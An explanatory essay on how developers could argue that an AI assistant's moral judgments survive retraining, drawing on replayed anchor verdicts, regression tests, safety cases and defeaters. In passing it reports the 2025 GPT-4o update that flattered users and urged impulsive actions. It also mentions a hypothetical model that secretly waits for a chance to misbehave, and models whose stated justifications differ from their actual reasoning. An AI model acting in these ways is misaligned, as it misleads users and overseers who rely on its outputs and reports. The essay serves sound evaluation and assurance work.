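# Coverage arguments for moral value preservation: what they would have to show

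## Settled moral judgments as a check on a changing AI system

A coverage argument for moral value preservation is an argument that an AI system has kept its values through a change because it still gives the same answers on a well-chosen set of moral cases. Developers seldom leave a system unchanged after release. They retrain it, adapt it to new tasks, rewrite its instructions and eventually replace it with a successor, and any of these steps may alter what it judges right or wrong. To detect such a shift, a developer can test the system on moral cases with settled answers before and after the change and compare the results. It is harder to say what the comparison establishes about the system's values as a whole. Even a successful coverage argument would show only that the system kept its values, which could be bad ones.

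### Updates and their side effects

A language model is a neural network that produces text by computing which words are likely to come next, given the words so far. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT, its assistant. Staff take a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it, continuing its training on a smaller set of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, reward signals score the responses, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores reflect such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In the year after May 2024, OpenAI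 released five major updates to one model, GPT-4o. Below, *update* is used more broadly to mean any change to the system that could alter its judgments, including a new set of instructions or a successor model.

An update made for one purpose can alter a model's judgments elsewhere because its moral views are not stored separately. The same parameters compute its answers about taxes and about lying to a friend. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a change to these parameters can show up anywhere in the model's behaviour. Many different adjustments would improve its answers on the training examples, and unless the developers add some constraint, training does not favour the one that leaves all other answers unchanged. Experiments support this. For instance, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape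 LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey opinions and found that the models' answers also shifted on questions outside the training set.

It also happened in a released product in April 2025, when OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the reward signal that had held sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, the automated tests had generally looked good, and so had a small user trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

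### Fixed points in ethics

An *anchor verdict* is a moral judgment on a specific case that developers treat as settled and require an updated system to keep. If an update overturns one, the developers have a warning that doesn't depend on a moral theory. This is useful because nobody has a complete written statement of the values an assistant should have, and people who try to write one soon disagree about principles. They agree more easily on particular cases. Two people with different accounts of why cruelty is wrong will usually agree that a given act of cruelty is wrong, and a program can check whether a model still gives that answer.

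Moral philosophy has a precedent for using settled judgments as a check. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) proposed testing general principles of justice against judgments that people already hold with confidence, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He called such convictions "provisional fixed points" that any conception of justice must fit. Only considered judgments count, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* are those made by someone who is able to judge well, in circumstances that allow it, and without a stake in the answer. Rawls also set aside judgments that people make with hesitation.

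People who write test cases for AI systems apply a similar filter. Kaplan kept a test question only if no reasonable reviewer would dispute the right answer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a good test task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This filter makes the anchors reliable, but it also removes the hard cases. Rawls was sure about religious intolerance and much less sure about the correct distribution of wealth and authority, and he wanted principles to guide him on the latter. A list of anchors chosen for certainty will include few or no questions of that second kind, although an assistant's users will certainly ask them.

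Rawls treated fixed points as provisional. When a principle conflicts with one, the reasoner may give up either, and goes back and forth until principles and judgments agree, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A test that replays anchors holds them fixed, so it counts every overturned anchor as a failure, even where the new verdict is better. That is the right result for a developer who asks only about preservation, but any developer who keeps such a list for long will want a deliberate way to retire anchors.

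A deeper difference is that Rawls was testing stated principles. Anyone who reads a principle that fits the fixed points can work out its verdicts on other cases within its scope. A language model comes with no such statement, so its developers have to infer what produced the verdicts they see. Even when the principles are stated, philosophers have worried that a good fit might be luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norman Daniels wanted independent support from background theories, so that principles would be more than accidental generalisations from the judgments they match. Critics, including Michael DePaul, suggested that a large enough number of cases might rule out accidental fits. A developer who relies on anchor verdicts is relying on DePaul's remedy, but has no stated principles to examine.

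Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau have defended a stronger kind of fixed point. Their examples include that it is pro tanto wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure, or to break a promise merely for convenience when someone is relying on it. "Pro tanto" means that the act is wrong as far as that feature goes, though something weightier might override it. On their view, these moral fixed points are conceptual truths. A set of norms for beings like us that left out too many of them would not be a moral system, and a person who rejected them would not be thinking competently about morality. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, object that this view implies that error theorists, who hold that no moral claim is true, have a conceptual deficiency. They argue that error theorists have none.

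A developer can find such propositions attractive as a source of anchors without taking sides in that dispute, since hardly anyone wants an assistant to abandon them. They first have to be turned into specific cases. One weakness for this purpose follows from Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's own account, in which the fixed points mark the boundary of morality and many different moral outlooks lie inside it. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept most of the list. An assistant could therefore move a long way, from something like one outlook to something like the other, without overturning any verdict that the two share.

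### Replaying old cases after each change

Software engineers re-run old tests whenever they change a program, because fixing one part often breaks another. AI developers have adopted this practice, called regression testing. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which a system should at first mostly fail, from regression tests, which check that it still handles everything it used to and which it should pass nearly 100% of the time. Once a system has mastered a capability test, that test can become a regression test. Anthropic's course material for programmers applies the idea to the files that steer an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. The tests run whenever someone changes those files, a change that lowers the pass rate goes to a reviewer before it takes effect, and every incident in use leads to a new permanent test. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework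 for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends a frozen set of test prompts for settings such as clinical research. The team runs it after any change to the model, its prompts or its documents, compares the results with earlier ones, and then accepts the update or rolls it back.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a strict version of such a guard for agents that write rules for their own future conduct. The model's parameters stay fixed, and each update adds a rule to its instructions. Before a rule becomes permanent, the guard replays up to three stored cases of the failure the rule is meant to repair and up to two cases that previously went well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule must raise the target score by at least 0.05 on one of the failures, and no score on any replayed case may fall by 0.05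 or more. A separate check replays the whole stored corpus under all the rules in force and fails if any case drops by 0.05 or more on any measure, regardless of gains elsewhere.

The guard rejected 383 proposed rules based on replay. Of these, 211 (55%) had repaired their target but damaged a case that previously worked, so checking only the target would have led to accepting all 211. Each round replayed at most two protected cases, so the true number of such conflicts may well be higher.

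Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that "replay detects only regressions the corpus exercises." They also note that their scores measure how reliably an agent completes tasks and do not establish anything about its values. The first limit is illustrated by one of their runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of long tasks in simulated applications. A guarded agent began 0.017 ahead of an unmodified copy in average score and finished 0.016 behind it, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every rule had passed its own test. The corpus check could not have detected the decline, because the loss was spread across many tasks, at less than 0.05 on average, and the corpus held only cases the system had already flagged as failures.

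Replaying anchor verdicts applies the same procedure to moral cases instead of tasks. It addresses part of a wider problem, which is whether the requirements on a system's behaviour still hold across successive updates and in the systems that succeed it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem constraint preservation.

### Safety cases and coverage arguments

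A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. This follows the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, which also asks that the case be compelling, comprehensible and valid. The practice grew out of industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts the resulting recommendations that operators should have to argue explicitly for the safety of their systems. Test results alone do not meet that demand, because someone still has to explain what they support and why. The UK AI Security Institute took up safety cases for advanced AI in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work of this kind for concentrating on justifying a finished system, when older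 industries use a safety case throughout a system's life. The criticism applies especially to a system under constant revision, because an argument that one version is safe does not by itself show that the next version is safe.

A *coverage argument* is an argument that a set of tested cases represents the space of situations well enough to support a claim about the whole space. In a safety case, it can link the test results to the conclusion. The results show that the old and new systems agree on the cases the developers tried. The coverage argument must include a reason to expect agreement on an *untested case*, a situation on which nobody has compared the two systems. The size of the test set alone doesn't provide that reason. A complete argument also needs premises about, among other things, how the developers chose their cases and how far agreement on one case carries over to another.

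### A thousand unchanged verdicts

Suppose a company offers the public an assistant for general advice and has collected 1,000 anchor verdicts over several years. In one case, a landlord turns away a tenant because of her race. In another, a hospital clerk reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity. The settled answer in both is that the person acts wrongly. The company now retrains the assistant to give better tax advice, puts all 1,000 cases to the old and new versions, and finds every verdict unchanged.

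A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so "unchanged" needs a definition. Kaplan cites a comparison of ChatGPT models by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which a model asked again disagreed with its own earlier answers at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. At those rates, putting 1,000 questions twice to the same assistant would yield 28 or 70 differences even without an update. A *changed verdict* is therefore a case on which the system's judgment after the update differs by more than its ordinary run-to-run variation. Suppose that the developer has asked each question often enough to tell the difference, and that none of the 1,000 verdicts has changed, which is the best result a replay of these anchors could give.

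The developer now wants to announce that the update preserved the assistant's values. The test result covers 1,000 cases, but the announcement covers every situation the assistant may meet, including the user who wants help persuading an ageing mother to sign over her house, the manager who wonders whether to keep quiet about layoffs until after the holidays, and many others that nobody has thought to write down. The retraining might have left all the assistant's moral judgments unchanged. Or, along with knowledge of taxes, it might have given the assistant a readiness to excuse small deceptions where money is at stake, which none of the 1,000 cases happens to test. The developer's records would be identical either way, but the announcement would be true only if the judgments were unchanged.

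## What "values preserved" could mean

When the company announces that its update preserved the assistant's values, it could mean several things, and evidence for one of them may do little to support another. The table names five possible claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The update changed no verdict in any possible situation | One changed verdict, however far-fetched the situation |
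| Rate | In expected use, changed verdicts are rarer than a stated rate, such as 1 in 1,000 | A representative sample of use in which they are clearly more common |
| Severity | No changed verdict is more serious than a stated level | One changed verdict above that level, however rare |
| Priority | The system ranks or weighs values against each other as it did before | A reliable difference in the ranking or the weights |
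| Reasons | The system reaches its verdicts on the same grounds as before | A case in which the grounds changed, even if the verdict did not |

### Counting changed verdicts and weighing them

No amount of testing could establish the exact claim, because the possible situations are endless. The claim is also stricter than a developer needs. Suppose retraining changed only the assistant's judgment about whether a colonist on Mars may sell her share of the oxygen. The exact claim would then be false, but the rate claim would still hold, because hardly any user will ask about this.

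The rate claim concerns the situations the assistant meets, so its truth depends on the users as well as the system. If better tax advice attracts thousands of small-business owners, questions about hiding income may become common, and a rate measured on last year's conversations would no longer apply. The rate claim also treats all changes alike. An assistant that answers a million moral questions a day can change nearly 1,000 verdicts daily and stay within a limit of 1 in 1,000. If 50 of those changes concern whether to help someone take over a confused parent's money, people can lose their savings even though the rate claim holds.

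The severity claim rules that out, but it is compatible with some changes that would violate the rate claim. For example, an assistant that begins to approve of white lies about unwanted gifts might change 5% of its verdicts without seriously harming anyone.

Developers who use the severity claim need a scale of seriousness, which they should set before they see the results. The size of the change in judgment is a poor measure of seriousness. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered the content of stories whose narrators' conduct was in question. Of the verdicts that changed, 58% reversed whether the narrator was culpable, and 42% did not. But a reversal over a forgotten birthday matters less than a slight shift of blame in a case of abuse. A useful scale would measure the effect on people if somebody acts on the new verdict.

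A single counterexample refutes the severity claim, as it does the exact claim. A sample with no serious changes shows only that serious changes are rare, so a developer needs some further reason to claim that there are none.

### Stable priorities, shifting severity

People often use "someone's values" to mean what that person puts first, which suggests the priority claim. An experiment on language shows how far this claim can diverge from the claims about verdicts. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave nine models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them to write out their reasoning in one of the two languages, testing all four combinations. The researchers took 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and adapted 1,048 from a Chinese benchmark. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support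 their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

To find out what had shifted, Li and colleagues fitted an equation to each model's verdicts under each combination:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₇x₇

Here P is the probability that the model judges the storyteller to have acted wrongly, and each x is a score for how strongly the story involves a particular value, such as care, loyalty or purity. The coefficients β₁ to β₇ measure how much each value affects the verdict, and β₀ measures how harsh the model's verdicts are overall. The order of the seven coefficients changed little across the language combinations. The mean rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 means an identical order, and every correlation exceeded 0.82. But the overall harshness changed, and verdicts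 changed with it. Each model's highest share of changed verdicts was between 16% and 37%. Li and colleagues call this calibration drift without value drift.

This experiment involved no update, but an update with the same effect would satisfy the priority claim and fail any sensible rate claim. An update could also do the opposite by reversing the order of two values that seldom conflict in an assistant's work, such as patriotism and reverence for the dead, while leaving almost every verdict the assistant gives in practice unchanged.

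Whether the models' values stayed the same is debatable. In their discussion, Li and colleagues write that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. In their conclusion, based on a qualitative reading of examples, they write that the language of reasoning activates "genuinely different moral frameworks". The regression favours the first description, though a correlation of 0.88 among seven values still allows about three pairs of neighbouring values to swap ranks. Some of the tested models had also helped score the stories for the values involved.

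The larger problem for a developer is that values, on any ordinary understanding, include how much wrongdoing someone excuses. The assistant that came out of its tax training ready to excuse small deceptions might still rank honesty exactly where it did before, so the developer could truthfully announce that its priorities were intact and still mislead users.

There may also be no stable ranking to preserve. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, repeatedly asked five models which of two acts, each violating a different principle, was morally worse. Such choices can reflect a ranking only if they are transitive, meaning that a model that treats A as worse than B and B as worse than C also treats A as worse than C. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking when the model had to follow it at least half the time on each pair, and 8 did when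 it had to follow it at least 90% of the time. Reversing the order in which the two acts appeared changed the ranking, or how the choices violated it, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

Pooling each model's choices hid all this. In Wasson and colleagues' pooled results, four of the five models had clear and nearly identical rankings, with physical harm at the top. For three of those four, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. The models answered without reasoning, and their rankings might be more consistent if they reasoned first. Still, a developer who compares average rankings before and after an update could find them identical even if neither version follows a consistent ranking across settings. The same doubt applies to Li and colleagues' coefficients, which also summarise hundreds of dilemmas.

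Even if a system's ranking of values were real and stable, we still wouldn't know how the system applies it. *Position* (2026) distinguishes which values a model shows from whether it can apply moral norms, and warns against using tests of values as a substitute for tests of norms.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Before the update, the assistant might condemn the hospital clerk for reading a neighbour's medical file because doing so violates the neighbour's privacy. Afterwards, it might condemn the clerk because the hospital logs every access and the clerk will be caught. The anchor verdict is preserved but the reasons claim is false, and the two versions would disagree about a clerk at a hospital that keeps no logs. A system can also keep its reasons and change its verdict. If the tax training taught the assistant that a certain transfer of a house cannot be undone, it might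 start to advise against transfers it used to approve, out of the same concern for the owner.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, switched thinking mode on and off in five models and compared how often their verdicts and stated reasons changed. Across 100 scenarios, 1% to 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The label each model gave for its ethical framework, such as utilitarian or deontological, changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios. In every model, the label changed more often than the verdict. Some of this is noise, because the label also varied between repeated runs in the same mode, on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios. The label is also weak evidence of how a model reached its verdict.

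A model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues call this general difficulty the *facsimile problem* in a roadmap published in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, existing moral test questions and commentary on them are already in the models' training text, so the roadmap calls for new questions designed so that a model can't pass by guessing the expected answer.

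Anchor verdicts are especially vulnerable to this problem. A case becomes an anchor because people agree about it, and such cases probably appear many times in the training text along with the agreed answer. A system that had only learned those answers could keep giving them after an update that changed how it handles everything else.

Existing tests do little to rule this out. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 33 also elicited justifications, but none investigated whether the justifications grounded the verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable, by which they mean that it reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them adequately, treats similar situations alike, and makes only understandable mistakes.

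They also object that nearly all test cases arrive with the morally relevant facts already picked out. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both kinds of case. On conventional short cases, human raters judged six models to be at least as good as ordinary people at every part of moral reasoning the study covered. When the researchers mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. Most anchors are conventional short cases. An update could leave the assistant's answers to all of them unchanged and still make it less likely to notice that a question about moving a mother's house into her son's name for tax reasons also raises the issue of whether she agreed.

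Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think pessimism about models has gone too far. They asked models to write marking criteria for moral dilemmas for which philosophers had already written their own. Three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria, although their free-form answers had scored only 68% to 72% against those criteria. So a model can identify a consideration as relevant and still leave it out of its advice. A developer could repeat the criteria-writing task after each update, but it might miss a subtle loss, because much smaller models scored almost as well, at 81% to 86%.

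A defender of verdict tests can reply that what an assistant says and does affects people, whatever produced it. A tenant turned away because of her race is not helped by an adviser's good reasons. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that people already trust, reject and act on models' moral outputs, although whether the models are competent remains an open question. Tests of behaviour can also reveal a good deal. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, define a form of competence that can be tested without access to a system's reasons. A system has it if its choices stay the same when only the wording changes, move in one direction as the stakes rise, do not look random, and never favour an option that everyone concerned considers worse. They put nine models in charge of simulated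 tasks, such as responding to a chemical leak, and found that rewording alone could shift how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points.

The reply is right about what a preservation claim should assert, because if two versions of an assistant behaved alike in every situation, a difference in their reasons would harm nobody. But developers see only some situations, and different sets of reasons can produce the same verdicts in those. The reasons therefore matter as evidence of how the assistant would behave in the others. Haas and colleagues defend tests of competence partly on this ground. In a passage that UAB Reporter quotes, they say competence is probably the best evidence of reliable moral performance at scale.

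### Updates that should change verdicts

Under all five claims, change is a failure, yet developers sometimes update a system because its judgments are bad. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o to stop the assistant from endorsing impulsive plans. A company that finds its assistant siding with landlords against tenants wants the next version to judge those disputes differently. If the correction works and such disputes are common, the rate claim will be false. This is the hardest objection to treating preservation as a goal, because improving a system's verdicts requires changing some of them.

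One proposal is to claim only that the update caused no *unexplained* change. Some changes have an innocent explanation, such as a new tax law or an instruction that the developers deliberately rewrote. The explanation that the new model reasons better is harder to check. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compares GPT-4o with o1-mini, a model built to reason at greater length. The researchers sent each model 1,000 separate requests about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and about pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. They also asked how many people would die, to catch answers that rested on a misreading. If the newer model in such a comparison approved of pushing the man more often and counted the deaths correctly, a developer could rule out a misreading as the cause. The developer still would not know whether the model had reasoned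 its way to a better view or had drifted towards a different moral theory.

Somebody has to judge the explanations, and the system itself is a poor candidate. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas and compared the type of argument in the reasoning before each verdict with the type in the justification after it. The two differed on at least 20% of dilemmas for every model whose reasoning could be scored. The paper also cites research in which leading models were more persuasive than expert human debaters, so a reviewer may find a bad explanation convincing.

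Henselmans and colleagues also tested how well each justification could be defended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote critical questions about the justification, the model that had given it answered them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored the answers. Both scorers were among the nine models under test, so they also scored their own answers. They agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed. This procedure can expose an explanation that contradicts itself or starts from a false premise. But by design, a utilitarian defence and a rival one both score well if they withstand the questions, so the old verdict and the new one could both pass.

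Developers know what they intended, but they also want to release their product, and OpenAI did so in April 2025 despite some testers' doubts. Anyone who must explain a hundred changed verdicts before launch will be tempted to accept the first explanation they find.

It would be better for the developers to write down before an update which kinds of verdict ought to change and in which direction. Any other change would then count against the update until someone with no stake in the release had reviewed the change. Unforeseen improvements would also have to wait for that review, but the delay seems tolerable.

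Even in this form, "no unexplained change" cannot replace the rate claim. People can explain only the changes they have seen, and a coverage argument is about cases nobody has compared. The advance list can, however, determine which changes count towards the rate.

### Anchoring present mistakes

A list of anchors also protects any mistakes it contains. In 1950, a panel of respectable reviewers in Britain or the United States would probably have agreed that a sexual relationship between two men was immoral, and might have thought it too obvious to discuss. If that judgment had been an anchor, it would have blocked every successor that saw the matter more clearly. An assistant that repeated it to millions of people would also have made it harder for society to change its mind.

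The usual answer is to anchor only the most settled cases. Snoswell and colleagues, who are sceptical of moral ground truth in general, make an exception for "extreme cases", which would allow anchors about torture or racial exclusion. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The reviewers of 1950 would also have called their case settled, and the men they condemned would not have been on the panel. Developers can consult a much wider range of people and drop any case on which those people disagree, but with each case dropped, the remaining list provides less evidence about everything else the assistant judges.

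This answer also justifies only the anchors. The rate claim limits changes in verdicts on contested questions too, where reasonable people disagree and a system may have the most to learn. A developer who accepts that claim therefore has to set a limit that leaves room for some change and declare the intended changes beforehand.

No test can establish the exact claim, and evidence about priorities or reasons is useful to the extent that it helps predict verdicts. A coverage argument therefore has to support both the rate claim, that undeclared changes of verdict in expected use are rarer than a stated rate, and the severity claim, that none of these changes is more serious than a stated level.

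## The argument set out premise by premise

Safety engineers write out a safety case as a tree, and a coverage argument is easier to examine in the same form. The top of the tree is the claim the engineers want others to accept, for example that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. The sub-claims below it should together establish it, and they are supported in turn by further sub-claims or evidence, such as test results. Each step also has conditions. For example, wind tunnel results support a claim about the open air only if the tunnel reproduces the gusts the drone will meet. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, record such conditions separately, as "sideclaims", because they are often the main source of doubt.

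### Goal structuring notation and defeaters

Researchers at the University of York developed a standard way of drawing the tree, *goal structuring notation*, in the 1990s. Claims, which the notation calls goals, go in rectangles, and arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it. A parallelogram between a claim and its sub-claims states the strategy, such as "argue over each identified hazard". Ovals hold assumptions, and boxes with rounded sides describe the context in which the claims apply. Circles at the bottom only refer to evidence, so the engineers have to state in a rectangle what they think the evidence shows.

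Engineers also look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt some part of an argument, because a neat diagram can still contain a bad one. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for the drone, which can fly safely in the current wind unless it meets unexpected turbulence higher up. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a crash last week in the same wind. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a faulty wind gauge. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the gauge may have been accurate but measured the wind on the ground, when the drone will fly at 100 metres.

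Under the *Assurance 2.0* method (2020), a finished case lists the defeaters that its writers have answered. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that if nobody can confirm or refute a defeater, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. Engineers may accept a remaining doubt only after showing that the risk is negligible. Gohar and colleagues want them to record each defeater's reasoning, its scope, the risk that remains and the events that should prompt a review. An assistant that changes several times a year will produce many such events.

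### The argument for the retrained assistant

The company with 1,000 anchor verdicts has retrained its assistant to give better tax advice. To state its conclusion, it has to set its two limits. Suppose it sets the rate at 1 in 1,000 and the seriousness at advice that could cause somebody to lose their home, savings or health. The full argument then runs as follows.

Evidence: after the update, all 1,000 anchor verdicts are unchanged.

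1. *Map premise.* The company has a coverage map, a list of the features on which situations differ, with their possible values, which it uses to choose and count test cases. The map includes every feature that could make the updated assistant judge differently.
2. *Sampling premise.* The 1,000 cases are numerous enough, and the company chose them in the right way, to represent the situations that users will bring.
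3. *Measurement premise.* The verdict that the assistant gives under test is the one that guides its conduct in use.
4. *Extension premise.* Agreement on the tested cases carries over to untested cases within a stated margin, here at most 1 changed verdict in 2,000.
5. *Tolerance premise.* The changed verdicts that may remain are rare and mild enough to accept, which means that they stay within both of the company's limits.
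6. *Repetition premise.* The argument still holds after many updates in a row.

Conclusion: in expected use, undeclared changes of verdict are rarer than 1 in 1,000, and none reaches the stated level of seriousness.

The unchanged anchors are not evidence for any of the six premises. A perfect replay does not show that the map is complete or that the assistant acts on the verdicts it gives. The company needs separate evidence for each premise, and most of it has to come from outside the test it has just run.

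| Premise | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Changed verdicts from many past updates, all of which the listed features explain; a search by outsiders for missing features | A changed verdict that depends on an unlisted feature |
| Sampling | A comparison of the anchors with records of what users ask | A topic that is common in use and nearly absent from the anchors |
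| Measurement | A match between test verdicts and what the assistant does for users in similar situations | An act that the assistant condemns when asked and assists when a user wants help |
| Extension | Past updates in which unchanged anchors went with very few changes on fresh cases | Fresh cases, similar to unchanged anchors, whose verdicts changed more often than the margin allows |
| Tolerance | A search aimed at serious changes, using a scale of harm that the company fixed beforehand | One serious changed verdict, or a total above the permitted rate |
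| Repetition | A comparison of each new version with the original, on cases kept out of training | A total change since the original that exceeds the limit, although each update stayed within it |

### Leaving out one premise at a time

In each of the following examples, all 1,000 anchors come through unchanged and the conclusion is still false.

Suppose the map lists who suffers from an act, how badly, and whether they agreed to it, but not whether the wrongdoer makes money. The company has anchors for every combination on the map, but all its cases of deception concern love affairs, exams and unwanted gifts. The tax training has made the assistant more willing to excuse a lie that saves money, and users ask about such lies every day. The company's count of cases would still look complete, because it includes only combinations of features that somebody thought to list. This makes the map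 premise unusually hard to support. A long search that finds no missing feature is some evidence for it, but how strong that evidence is depends on who searched and how.

A complete map does not help if the company places too few anchors in part of it. Suppose 2% of users' moral questions concern the money of someone with dementia, and the update changes one in ten of these verdicts. That is 2 changes in every 1,000 questions, twice the limit. If only three anchors deal with the subject, and each has a one in ten chance of changing, there is a 73% chance that none of them changes (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

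The measurement premise fails if the assistant's answers don't match its conduct. For example, the updated assistant might still say that it is wrong to hide rental income from the tax office. But when a user asks it to fill in a tax return and mentions that the tenant pays in cash, it leaves out the rent, which the old version would have included.

Because anchors are clear cases, a small change in how much wrongdoing the assistant excuses may not affect its judgment of any of them. For example, it might still condemn a son who empties his mother's bank account but no longer object to one who does her shopping and secretly pays himself a little extra each month. Both cases involve a relative, a dependent person and money taken without consent, yet agreement on the first did not carry over to the second, so the extension premise fails. Someone could instead argue that the map is at fault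 because it doesn't list how clear-cut a case is. Adding that feature would be a sensible repair, but which premise is at fault matters little as long as someone checks for the problem.

If the margin of 1 in 2,000 holds, the rate claim is true. But the severity claim is false if the few changed verdicts include whether to report a carer who hits a patient. The severity claim therefore depends almost entirely on the tolerance premise and gets less support from a replay of anchors than any other part of the conclusion.

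Finally, suppose every update stays within the margin when the company compares it with the previous version. After ten updates, as many as 1 verdict in 200 may differ from the original, five times the limit. Ten updates would take two years at the pace OpenAI revised GPT-4o. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the accumulated change, but only if the test cases have not leaked into the training data.

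### Existing templates for AI safety cases

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early safety-case template for advanced AI. It sorts arguments by what would keep an AI system from causing a catastrophe: the system lacks the ability, control measures stop it, it is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. To argue that a system is trustworthy, developers first show that it behaves as intended wherever they can check it reliably, and then that it will continue to do so in use. The anchor argument has the same two steps. Replaying the cases belongs to the first, and the six premises state what the second would require.

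One of Clymer and colleagues' example arguments, modeling generalization, comes close to the extension premise. Developers study how similarly trained models have carried their behaviour over to new situations, and use those patterns to predict what the present model will do. For instance, a model that secretly waits for a good moment to misbehave uses computation to decide whether the moment has come. Developers could test how far training removes reasoning that does not help with the task, and use the result to judge how likely such a model is. Clymer and colleagues rate the argument as practical but only moderately strong, because developers have to extend the pattern to cases where they cannot collect data, and the analogy may not hold.

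The analogy could be closer for moral verdicts. The company could take its last 20 updates, replay the anchors for each, and compare the old and new versions on several thousand fresh cases. If the updates that changed no anchor never changed more than 1 fresh verdict in 2,000, the company would have direct evidence for its margin. This is the best support a developer could realistically get for the extension premise. But 20 updates is a small sample, and the pattern may not hold under a new training method.

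Clymer and colleagues also discuss black swans, which are failures too rare for tests to catch but severe enough that even one is unacceptable. They think that developers cannot rule these out in a large population of AI systems, and suggest designing for fault tolerance, so that serious harm would require several systems to fail together. The tolerance premise could use the same idea, for example by having a different model check any advice that concerns another person's money. A second copy of the assistant would be a poor checker because it would probably share the changed verdict.

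*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the whole system in which a model works. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is balanced because it weighs safety against other ethical principles, such as fairness and human autonomy. It is integrated because it connects technical claims with social and engineering ones, and grounded because it relies on established safety practice. Its sub-arguments cover the ethics of using the system, the safety of the system as a whole, the safety of models trained for one purpose, and the safety of general-purpose models.

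Most of the anchor argument would fall under the last of these, but the tolerance premise would not. A slightly laxer view of a son's access to his mother's account may do little harm in an assistant that only talks, but if the assistant can move money, the account could be emptied before anybody notices. The company therefore cannot judge how serious a changed verdict is by examining the model alone.

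*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which Habli co-wrote, objects that safety cases for advanced AI borrow the name of an engineering practice but neglect its methods. One of these is hazard analysis, in which engineers identify events that could cause harm, estimate their likelihood and severity, and then eliminate or reduce the risks. Another is explaining how the evidence supports the claim. One published case about cyberattacks gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports it. The paper also compares AI with aviation. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests in which they don't crash are only part of the case for their safety.

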